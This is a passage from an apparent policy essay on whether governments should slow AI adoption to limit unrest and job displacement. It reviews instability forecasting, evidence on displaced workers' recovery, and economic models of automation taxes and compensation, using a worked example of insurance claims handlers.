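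In 2010 Peter Turchin used the theory to forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though unrest there had been declining for 25 to 40 years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and the United Kingdom followed the same pattern.

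Turchin published the forecast in advance, and it got the direction right. But he was evaluating his own theory, and the forecast gave neither a probability nor a size for the increase in unrest. Most of the new unrest was also peaceful. After 2010, American demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots, and a gathering of 100 people was enough to count as a demonstration. A democracy can have many more demonstrations without being any closer to collapse.

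Unrest also increased in France, Italy and Spain, for which there was no full model. The theory may apply there too, but a common cause that the index leaves out, such as the 2008 global financial crisis, could have produced the same pattern.

Roman's objection to explanations based on class conflict also applies here. Low wages and rivalry within elites are common, so testing the theory requires knowing how often they pass without a breakdown. Turchin and Korotayev cite detailed studies of at least twenty historical crises, but a collection of crises can't provide that rate.

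For AI, the index has one advantage over the instability model, because AI could directly change one of its inputs, the relative wage. But the index might still respond too slowly to be useful in a pacing rule. Suppose half the population works, the average wage is 1.2 times GDP per person, and AI cuts this relative wage by 20 percent. MMP rises by 25 percent. But the formula assigns the income workers lose to the elite, whose members then have less reason to fight over money, so EMP falls by 23 percent. If debt, trust and the size of the elite stayed the same, Ψ would fall by about 4 percent. Ψ would rise later, as the bigger rewards drew more people into the elite.

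### Asking forecasters directly

An organiser can ask people to estimate the risk instead of using a statistical model. The organiser writes a question with a deadline and a clear test, such as whether riots will kill more than 100 people in a given country before 2029. Experts or superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) each give a probability, and the organiser combines their answers, often by taking the median. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays out if the event happens, and its price serves as the estimate.

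Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score each forecast by its squared error, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Philip Schrodt of Parus Analytics writes in a set of slides that superforecasters are about as accurate as the task force's models on political questions. He adds that prediction markets and subject experts brought only marginal improvements.

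Human forecasters can take account of a new technology, which a model fitted to the years 1955 to 2003 can't. However, accuracy scores are almost useless for judging their forecasts of very rare events. If one forecaster gives a collapse a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.1 percent, and nothing happens, both get nearly perfect scores, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. It would take hundreds of similar questions to find out who was closer. Forecasters could build a record on shorter-term questions about AI, such as how many claims handlers will be out of work next year. A good record would be a reason to trust their forecasts about jobs, but weaker evidence that they can foresee a collapse.

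### The difference that speed makes

Suppose that a panel with an excellent record puts the chance of deadly riots at 6 percent if insurers dismiss 180,000 claims handlers in one year. If automating over four years would reduce the chance to 1 percent, slowing down might be well worth the cost. If it would reduce the chance only to 5.5 percent, the government should probably look for another remedy. The forecast of 6 percent is compatible with either. A pacing rule needs the difference between two risks:

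Δ = *p*(fast) − *p*(slow)

No past data directly show how the speed of AI deployment changes the risk of social collapse. A country can automate its claims departments in one year or in four, but nobody can observe what would have happened at the other speed. Comparing it with a slower country could be misleading, because countries that adopt AI slowly may also be poorer or more heavily regulated, and either could affect the chance of unrest.

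Changing a good predictor of collapse may also fail to lower the risk. Infant mortality helps to predict civil war, perhaps because it is high where the state is weak. A vaccination campaign would save children's lives, but it might do nothing to prevent a war. Goldstone and colleagues point out that predicting an event is different from explaining it.

Moving to a safer system can mean passing through a more dangerous one. Countries on their way from autocracy to democracy often become partial democracies, and partial democracies with factionalism had by far the highest risk. Slow automation might similarly prolong a dangerous transition. Four years of announced job cuts could keep insurance workers angry through an election, while a single year of cuts with generous compensation might be over before the campaign began.

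A government could run an experiment to measure part of the effect of deployment speed. It could let insurers in randomly chosen regions automate two years before those elsewhere, then compare unemployment and trust in government between the two groups of regions. The results would be good evidence about how speed affects jobs but much weaker evidence about collapse, because no region would be likely to collapse and unrest in one could spread to the others.

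### Damage without a starting date

Forecasts of civil war work partly because researchers can date the start of a war. AI may also harm institutions in ways that have no clear start date. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways this could happen, including overloaded public agencies and a flood of plausible content that takes far more work to check than to produce.

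One of their examples is public consultation. Officials tend to treat a well-argued submission as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the issue. If everybody uses AI to write submissions, that sign disappears, and officials may misread what the public wants even if every submission is honest. No single submission is harmful, so testing the model that wrote it would not reveal the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that some of these risks persist however well developers make their models behave, so time for technical safety research would not remove them.

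Suppose such pressures reduce the capacity of a country's institutions by 2 percent each year. After twenty years, the institutions would have lost a third of their capacity. A forecaster who repeatedly estimated the chance of collapse within the next two years might correctly give a low figure every time, even as the country became less able to survive a banking crisis or a wave of riots. If the losses took longer than a few decades, Tainter would call them decline rather than collapse, so a pacing rule that covers only sudden collapse could miss them.

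### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

An accurate warning can look wrong if the government acts on it. Suppose a panel warns ten times of a 40 percent chance of serious unrest, and each time the government slows adoption and halves the risk. On average, unrest will follow two of the warnings instead of four. The panel will seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, although its estimates were correct.

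Conflict forecasters have faced a version of this problem. In February 2015 the Nigerian army began a major offensive against the Islamist group Boko Haram in the north-east. Violence there fell, which led to false alarms in a statistical forecast that *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) evaluates. The paper argues that the long-term risk of conflict in the area never went away, so aid sent to such places might not be wasted. This is a fair point, but it could be used to excuse any failed forecast. To distinguish real risks that didn't materialise from errors, researchers need to check many such places over many years.

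Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. The panel could give a 40 percent chance of unrest if adoption isn't slowed and 20 percent if it is. But if the government then slowed adoption, events would test only the second figure, so the estimated benefit of slowing would remain untested.

### What rough estimates can still do

Even so, a government doesn't need precise probabilities to compare two plans. Suppose a panel puts the chance of mass unemployment among claims handlers at 30 percent if insurers automate in one year and 10 percent if they take four. It puts the chance of serious unrest at 5 percent without mass unemployment. With mass unemployment, its best guess is 20 percent, but it considers anything from 10 to 40 percent plausible.

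| Chance of unrest if there is mass unemployment | Risk with one-year plan | Risk with four-year plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.5 percent | 5.5 percent | 1 point |
| 20 percent | 9.5 percent | 6.5 percent | 3 points |
| 40 percent | 15.5 percent | 8.5 percent | 7 points |

The panel is very unsure how much slowing would help, since the highest figure is seven times the lowest, but the four-year plan is safer in every row. That ranking holds as long as slower automation makes mass unemployment less likely and mass unemployment makes unrest more likely. Critics of the estimate would have to dispute one of those two claims, and debating them is more useful than debating whether the true risk is 6 or 15 percent.

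This is a good reply to anyone who thinks uncertain estimates are worthless, but it supports comparing plans more than it supports setting a threshold. If the law required slower deployment whenever the risk of unrest passed 10 percent, the panel's range for the one-year plan, 6.5 to 15.5 percent, would include values above and below that threshold. The panel could tell the minister which plan was safer, but not whether the law required slower deployment.

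## How fast can workers and institutions adapt?

In the claims example, the four-year plan leaves no handler unemployed because 60,000 of them retire or find other work each year. A government setting an actual limit would need a real estimate of that rate. The closest evidence comes from workers harmed by foreign competition and earlier automation, and it suggests that people take far longer to recover their incomes than to change jobs.

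### How long displaced workers take to recover

Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song (2014) used American social security records to follow workers whose industries later faced a surge of Chinese imports, including what those workers earned after leaving a shrinking industry. *Optimal Gradualism*, by Lehr and Restrepo, reports that workers lost 7 percent of a year's initial income between 1991 and 2007 for each extra percentage point of exposure to Chinese imports. If losses rise in proportion, ten extra points cost a worker about 70 percent of a year's income.

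Cortes (2016) studied automation using a long-running survey of American families. Wages in routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, have declined since 1985. People who held those jobs in 1985 could move to other work, but on average they still bore about 70 percent of the decline. If routine wages fell 20 percent behind other wages, for example, these workers would end up about 14 percent behind.

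Lehr and Restrepo modeled whether governments should tax automation temporarily. For the model, they inferred from such losses, which other economists had measured, what share of workers in disrupted jobs move to undisrupted ones each year. If workers move at a constant annual rate *α*, the fraction still in disrupted jobs after *t* years is *e*^(−*αt*).

| Disruption | Share moving each year | Moved within ten years | Years until half have moved |
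|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs | 2.7 percent | 24 percent | 26 |
| Chinese import competition | 1.8 percent | 16 percent | 39 |
| Colombia's trade liberalisation | 3 percent | 26 percent | 23 |

At the rate for routine jobs, a 45-year-old would have only about a 42 percent chance of moving before turning 65.

The claims example assumed that 20 percent of handlers leave each year, almost seven times the highest rate in the table. The gap is so large partly because the 20 percent includes handlers who retire or take a job at half the pay, while the rates in the table count only moves to work that the disruption has not touched. A labour minister who looked only at turnover could conclude that handlers were coping when many had simply accepted lower pay.

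But the table does not give a speed limit for adoption, because in the model each worker moves at the same rate however many others are looking for work. Dismissing 180,000 handlers at once would therefore not make any of them wait longer. Slowing adoption shortens the wait only if there is crowding, meaning that the rate drops when too many people need new work at the same time. Colombia cut its effective tariffs from 75 to 25 percent in two years, whereas routine jobs declined over decades, yet workers moved at similar rates in both cases. This is weak evidence against crowding, since the countries and the shocks differ in many other ways.

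Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite a finding by Jacobson and colleagues (1993) that displaced workers lost more earnings in regions where employment was growing slowly. A town would become one of these regions if all its insurers closed their claims departments in the same year.

Recovery also varies widely among workers, which can't be seen in averages. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, income can remain unstable for 15 to 20 years after a job loss, and some displaced workers die earlier. Workers who moved into jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would have earned without the job loss, but those who moved into less demanding jobs never caught up. Four years after mass layoffs, workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, while those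 under 50 had virtually no employment losses.

### An index of who can adapt

Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. Three of its four components are workers' liquid wealth, the density of jobs where they live, and the share of them aged 55 or older. Liquid wealth means assets such as savings, minus unsecured debts, and excludes homes, businesses and vehicles. A larger share of older workers lowers an occupation's score.

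The fourth component is how well their skills transfer to other jobs. For occupation *i*, it is

*T*ᵢ = Σⱼ *E*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ),

where *E*ⱼ is the number of people working in another occupation *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar the skills of the two occupations are, and *g*ⱼ is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for *j* by 2034. An occupation scores well if it resembles jobs that are common and growing.

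For each component, Manning and Aguirre measured how many standard deviations an occupation lies from the average. They averaged the four results with equal weights and converted that average to a percentile. A score of 30 means a typical worker in the occupation is better placed than 30 percent of American workers.

The result is more reassuring than a list of exposed jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Marketing managers and web designers, for instance, score close to 100. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, combine high exposure with adaptive capacity in the bottom quarter. Most of them do clerical or administrative work. They include 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, who score 14, and 2.5 million general office clerks, who score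 22. The 229,000 insurance claims and policy processing clerks, the closest real equivalent of the claims handlers, score 30.

A government could use the index to decide whom to help first, but not to decide how many layoffs a year are too many, because a percentile only ranks workers against each other. If every household lost half its savings, the country would be much less able to absorb layoffs, but the scores would barely change.

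The transferability component could also be too optimistic in the situation a pacing rule is meant for. A claims clerk's skills transfer most easily to other clerical jobs, and AI might shrink those at the same time. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from smaller shocks. They write that many clerks moving into child care could make child-care workers more vulnerable too, even though AI can do little of that work.

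### How fast AI is spreading

In September 2023, 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

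Part of the rise comes from a change in the survey. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). But adoption had already risen by 68 percent in the year before the change, by Allen's (2026) calculation in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Big firms are also more likely to use AI, so the 18 percent of firms that used it around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

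None of these figures can be compared with the recovery rates above to see which is faster, because they count a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its claims department with AI.

A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia comes closer to measuring job loss. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm between 2023 and 2025, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs, from 2026 to 2028. That is fewer than 600,000 jobs a year across the four countries, compared with the two million American truck drivers whom Dimon imagined losing their jobs at once. American employees expected a small increase in jobs instead.

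### The missing young workers

AI's effect on jobs, if it has one yet, is most visible among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss.

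Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The four-year plan for the claims handlers would look much the same in payroll data. The gap may therefore be the result of gradual adjustment, and it doesn't show that AI is moving too fast for workers to adapt. Young people who never get hired would still be harmed, and the harm can last, since people who enter the labour market in a recession often earn less for years.

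The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 to 9 percent. The adjustment might remove a distortion, such as the pandemic's damage to education, or it might remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that universities teach. A bigger reason for caution is that a national survey shows a difference of only 2 percent between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, while the ADP data show 13 percent over a comparable period.

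*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so the two causes are hard to separate.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from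 zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the timing also fits, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll analysis, which reduced the 18 percent difference only to 15 percent. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements rather than payrolls.

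Other evidence is mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds less hiring of young people in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but also some shifts that began around the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. A study described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) found that entry-level employment at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. Firms that can afford a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, so this is weak evidence that AI creates junior jobs.

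The dispute matters for pacing because slower AI adoption would do little for young graduates if remote work is what keeps them from getting hired. Even if AI is the main cause, economists would need to find a growing number of people who are out of work or stuck in worse jobs to show that adaptation has failed, not just a fall in hiring for some jobs. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two thirds of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by just under 2 percent. Employment grew in every older group, though, so the young have still fallen behind. They may catch up, since *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues from historical American data that job losses show up before job creation.

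### Courts, schools and regulators

Institutions adapt differently from workers. A court that doesn't know how to handle AI-generated evidence may settle the question with one ruling, while a school system can spend ten years on a new curriculum. It is therefore more useful to measure how long a particular protection takes to start working than how much change an institution can absorb per year.

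*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to classify those protections. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing which systems exist or how widely they spread. Society can make a harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from causing initial harm (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy).

One of the paper's examples is election manipulation. Suppose that, a week before a vote, somebody circulates a fake recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes. To avoid such interference, a legislature can make it a crime, and social networks can require proof that an account belongs to a human. To defend against it, schools can teach people to question recordings, and regulators can promote technology that records where media came from. If many voters believe the recording anyway, an impartial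 investigation can establish what happened, and in extreme cases the country can hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

Protections against fake election recordings take very different amounts of time to work. A 14-year-old who takes a class about them in 2026 will not vote until about 2030 in most countries, and most current voters will never take the class. A legislature could ban the recordings within months, but the ban will not deter someone abroad whom the police cannot reach. Investigating a recording and rerunning the election require little new technology, so a country with trusted courts and election officials already has some protection.

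A country also has to find out whether its protections work. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect. They call the capacity to do this resilience. For national elections, a country may be able to measure the effect only once every four years. If it prepares defences against voice cloning just after an election in 2026, it will first test them in 2030, when the software may have had four more years of marked improvement.

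Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing the most advanced systems in stages, to give society more time to adapt. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Delaying the release of better voice-cloning software by a year would help a country whose parliament is already considering an election law more than a country that has not started drafting one.

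### Do organisations already slow adoption enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations already limit how quickly AI is adopted. Before a company can rely on AI for important work, it has to change its procedures, train its staff and often satisfy a regulator. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

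Recent surveys mostly support this. Among 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 percent used AI in 2026, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Of those using AI, 84 percent said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Owners who sign up for such a programme aren't typical, but they are probably ahead of other owners in adopting AI, not behind.

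However, organisations slow down for their own reasons, and their pace may not suit their workers. Routine jobs declined slowly, over decades, yet the people who held them in 1985 still bore most of the loss. Employers can also respond to AI before reorganising anything. A manager who expects to need fewer junior staff next year can stop hiring them now.

The national pace of adoption may also hide much faster change in a single occupation. If five insurers employed most of the country's claims handlers, five decisions could put most handlers out of work while the share of firms using AI barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to slow adoption across the whole economy, where a limit would often restrict firms that were already moving slowly. Their argument is weaker against a limit for one occupation, which would do little harm if they are right but matter a lot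 if they are wrong.

### Do people adapt only by exposure?

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems early so that people can get used to each before the next arrives. It argues that people adapt to AI by living with it, so holding systems back makes the eventual shock larger. Suppose AI becomes able to do another 10 percent of a claims handler's work each year. With yearly releases, insurers and handlers face a change of 10 percent at a time. If the developer keeps training new systems but releases nothing for three years, insurers and handlers face a change of 30 percent at once.

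That is a strong objection to delaying deployment while capability development continues, but it does not apply to a limit on adoption, such as the labour minister's cap of 60,000 automated posts a year. Under the cap, every insurer could try each new system and handlers could anticipate the changes, but the jobs would disappear gradually.

People can also adapt to a technology before they are exposed to it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks in anticipation of attackers using AI to find security flaws.

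Seeing what AI can do is most useful to people who can still change their plans. A school-leaver who watches a chatbot settle an insurance claim may decide to study something other than insurance, and would lose that warning if the developer kept the system secret. A 58-year-old claims handler with little in savings may learn from the same demonstration that the job is disappearing, but be unable to do much about it.

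## When do economic models favour slower adoption?

Suppose a new technology can replace 100,000 workers, and the rest of the economy can hire 25,000 of them at the start of each year. If employers automate every job at once, 75,000 people are idle in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third, for a total of 150,000 worker-years of idleness. If employers automate 25,000 jobs a year, nobody is idle. But people still do 75,000 of the jobs in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third, so the country gives up 150,000 job-years of automation.

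The totals match because pacing keeps each worker in the old job for exactly as long as they would otherwise have been idle. Pacing is therefore better if a worker loses more from a year of idleness (*I*) than everybody else gains from a year of automating one job (*A*).

If a worker earns $50,000 a year and a machine does the same work for $5,000, *A* is $45,000. The worker loses $50,000 in pay, minus the value of the free time, plus any lasting damage to health or later earnings. If these adjustments cancel out, pacing is better by $5,000 per job-year, or $750 million in total. But if the machine does better work, worth another $20,000 a year, *A* rises to $65,000 and automating at once is better by $2.25 billion. An employer deciding alone would automate at once in both cases, because it saves $45,000 or more per job and doesn't bear the losses from idleness.

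If the economy could re-employ 50,000 people a year, automating all the jobs at once would cause only 50,000 worker-years of idleness, and automating 50,000 jobs a year would give up 50,000 job-years of automation. *I* and *A* would not change, so the same plan would be better, but the stakes would be two thirds smaller. For a government that prefers pacing, the right pace would double to 50,000 jobs a year. If it kept to 25,000, it would give up another 100,000 job-years of automation without preventing any idleness.

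In this example the best plan is always one of two extremes, because every year a worker spends idle does the same harm. Economists who have modelled the problem let the harm vary over time or with the number of people affected, and they usually recommend a temporary slowdown.

### Taxing automation while workers move

Lehr and Restrepo estimated that only about 3 percent of workers in disrupted jobs move to undisrupted ones each year. They then worked out how heavily a government should tax automation while workers make that move.

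In one model, a technology arrives that can do certain jobs, and its cost falls over time. Competition pushes wages in those jobs down to the cost of the technology, while wages everywhere else rise. People in the disrupted jobs stay employed, so the harm is low pay until they can move to other jobs. In the long run, everyone has moved and is better off. A tax makes the technology more expensive, which keeps wages higher for those who have not yet moved.

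The best tax on a technology at any moment, as a share of its cost, is

*τ* = Σₓ (*W*ₓ / *M*) × (*v*ₓ − 1) × *e*ₓ.

Here *W*ₓ is the total pay of a group of workers *x*, and *M* is what firms spend on the technology. *v*ₓ is the value of an extra dollar to that group relative to the average person, and *e*ₓ is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent. Suppose the disrupted workers earn twice what firms spend on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20 percent more to them than to the average person, and *e*ₓ is 0.2. The effect on this group adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. As people leave the disrupted jobs, *W*ₓ shrinks, and the tax eventually falls to zero.

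Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1986 would have started at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. Their introduction gives a narrower range of 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade. In the most cautious case, the tax falls from 7 percent to 2.5 percent by 2010. Without a tax, automation makes disrupted workers worse off by the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption and everyone else better off by 8 percent. The tax makes disrupted workers better off by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

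If workers can save and borrow, the best policy is more drastic at the start, holding automation back entirely for about five years so that people can build up savings. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and promising to deploy it gradually six years later. The policy is close to a waiting period, but it helps only workers who know they will lose their jobs and earn enough to save.

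They also applied the model to Colombia, which cut its tariffs in two years. The best policy would still have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began. The two-year pace would have been right only if about 20 percent of workers in the exposed industries had moved each year.

These results don't support slowing capability development. A small tax on adoption costs the economy very little, because it first discourages uses that were barely worth the money, and it raises revenue. Slower technical progress makes even the best uses more expensive and raises no revenue. When Lehr and Restrepo halved the rate at which automation technology improves in their model, welfare fell by 0.42 percent, even without a tax. Under the best tax, faster progress is always an improvement, because a government can use the tax to delay adoption for as long as it likes.

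### When slowing is efficient

Lehr and Restrepo's tax slightly reduces the country's output in exchange for a less painful transition. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2023) argue that a government should slow automation even if it has no interest in making incomes more equal.

This argument requires that displaced workers take time to move to a new occupation and can't borrow much against the higher pay they expect once they have moved. They then have to cut their spending sharply now, even though they will be better off later, so a dollar today is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years.

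Firms discount future returns less than displaced workers do. Suppose a robot costs $100 today and adds $150 to output in ten years. A shareholder who discounts the future at 3 percent a year values that return at $112 today, so the firm buys the robot. A displaced worker who discounts at 6 percent a year because money is tight values it at only $84. A government that counts both people values the return less than the firm does, and would want the firm to buy fewer robots early on. The money not spent on robots is then available for consumption in the years when displaced workers are short of money.

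Beraja and Zorzi separate this argument from concern about inequality by weighting people's welfare so that the government would not redistribute anything in an economy without these obstacles. The remaining gain comes from better timing, and it would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely.

In a version of the model fitted to American data, the best policy slows automation so that it takes 22 years, rather than 15, to get halfway to its final level. The tax starts at about 5 percent, climbs to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 percent.

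That is a small gain, and the estimate is fragile. The 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation* put it at about 4 percent, twenty times as much. Beraja and Zorzi recommended slowing automation in both versions, so the direction of the result has held up better than its size. A gain of 4 percent would justify a good deal of bureaucracy and some mistakes, but badly designed rules could easily wipe out a gain of 0.20 percent.

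### Crowding in the retraining queue

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker's chance of moving to another job doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, assumes that this chance falls as more workers try to move at once. He changes only the speed of automation and holds constant the number of jobs that AI eventually automates.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. If *J* is the share of workers whose jobs AI eventually automates and *κ* is the speed of adoption, the largest share of the workforce displaced in a single year is *Jκ*/4. Doubling the speed of adoption doubles this peak but doesn't change the total share of workers displaced.

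Displaced workers then either retrain and find different work, or give up and leave the workforce for good. Each year 20 percent of the unemployed retrain successfully, however many there are. Crowding harms workers by making more of them give up, which happens when the newly unemployed outnumber the people completing retraining, and when earlier retrainees have pushed down wages in the jobs the unemployed hope to get.

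| | Slow adoption (*κ* = 0.15) | Fast adoption (*κ* = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which displacement peaks | 20 | 3 |
| Workforce displaced per year at the peak | 1.3 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Final share of people still in the workforce | 93.2 percent | 85.3 percent |
| Final wage in non-routine jobs, compared with the start | 79.6 percent | 84.6 percent |

Wages end up higher after fast adoption because fewer people are left to compete for the remaining jobs. Looking only at workers' pay would therefore make the faster transition seem better.

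In Levy Yeyati's model, firms don't bear the harm from the crowding they cause, so they adopt AI too fast. He calculates a best speed of 0.36, at which displacement peaks at about 3 percent of the workforce a year. He compares this with a market speed of 0.90, which he calls illustrative and did not estimate from actual adoption rates. The model therefore supports the claim that firms adopt too fast if crowding is serious, but it can't establish that they are now adopting at 2.5 times the best speed.

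Several assumptions also push the result towards slower adoption. Levy Yeyati counts a year outside the workforce as five times as harmful as a year of unemployment. Total labour income over a century differs by only 0.7 percent between the two speeds in the table, so the case for slowing depends heavily on that weight. There is some reason for a high weight, since people who give up on work can lose their health and skills as well as their pay. But his baseline also omits the wage gains that other workers get from higher productivity, and he acknowledges that this overstates the case for intervention.

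A larger problem is that nobody in the model retires. A worker who gives up looking for work at 55 is still counted as missing from the workforce 80 years later. In reality, that worker would reach pension age within about a decade, and younger people would enter other occupations. Lehr and Restrepo account for this by replacing 2 percent of workers with new entrants each year. The same change would probably shrink Levy Yeyati's gap of 8 percentage points over time, though the gap could still last for much of a career.

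His policy advice is less restrictive than the paper's title suggests. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, as greater hiring capacity does in the example of the 100,000 workers. He recommends expanding retraining before displacement peaks and then letting adoption accelerate. Employers can also retrain their own staff, which keeps them out of the public queue.

The best speed of adoption is also slower when the displaced workers are older. In *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati splits displaced workers into young and old, and assumes that the old complete retraining at 60 percent of the rate of the young and are more likely to give up. He finds that fast adoption and an older workforce do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. A country whose clerks are mostly in their fifties should therefore automate clerical work more slowly than a country whose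 clerks are mostly in their thirties, if their retraining systems are equally good. The workforce goes on ageing during a delay, but with his figures this effect is far too small to justify hurrying.

### Paying people instead of waiting

The case for delay is weaker if a government can compensate the people who lose. In the version of the opening example where the machine does better work, automating at once is worth $65,000 for each of the 150,000 job-years, or $9.75 billion. Paying every idle worker a full wage of $50,000 costs $7.5 billion. That leaves $2.25 billion that the country would not get with pacing, and workers are paid the same either way.

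The economists who favour slowing accept this logic. Lehr and Restrepo write that the government would have no reason to tax automation if it could direct transfers to exactly the workers whose jobs were disrupted. Beraja and Zorzi agree that transfers large enough to remove the borrowing problem would be better in principle. They add that the market outcome would be efficient if workers could insure themselves before anyone knew which occupations technology would take over. Most claims handlers are too late to buy such insurance, because an insurer that knew about the new system would charge them nearly the full expected loss.

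So the disagreement is about how close real programmes can get. The American record is poor. Trade Adjustment Assistance offers money and retraining to workers displaced by imports, but only after officials certify that imports were the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments from the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income workers lost to trade. Broader programmes don't need to establish a cause, but they also pay people unaffected by automation and may encourage some of them to work less. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government in their model choose the best combination of policies, it raised income tax rates by only about 1 percentage point to fund a wider safety net and left the automation tax almost unchanged. The existing safety net does help, though, and accounting for it makes the best automation tax smaller and shorter-lived.

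Beraja and Zorzi estimate that paying about $20,000 to each worker whose job is automated would help those workers as much as the automation tax would. They describe the total as several orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, but this is partly because that budget is so small. Compensating the 100,000 workers in the example would cost $2 billion, which a rich country could afford. In their 2022 draft, a payment of $10,000 achieved less than slowing automation did, because a single payment did little for people who were still short of money years later. That is a better argument for paying people over a longer period than for delaying automation.

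A tax on automation also has to apply to the right technology. In Lehr and Restrepo's most cautious case, the best tax rate in 1996 was 4.5 percent for technology that replaced clerks and 6.1 percent for technology that replaced production workers. The same language model might replace one clerk and make another more productive. Officials who can't tell which workers AI has displaced may also be unable to tell which software displaced them.

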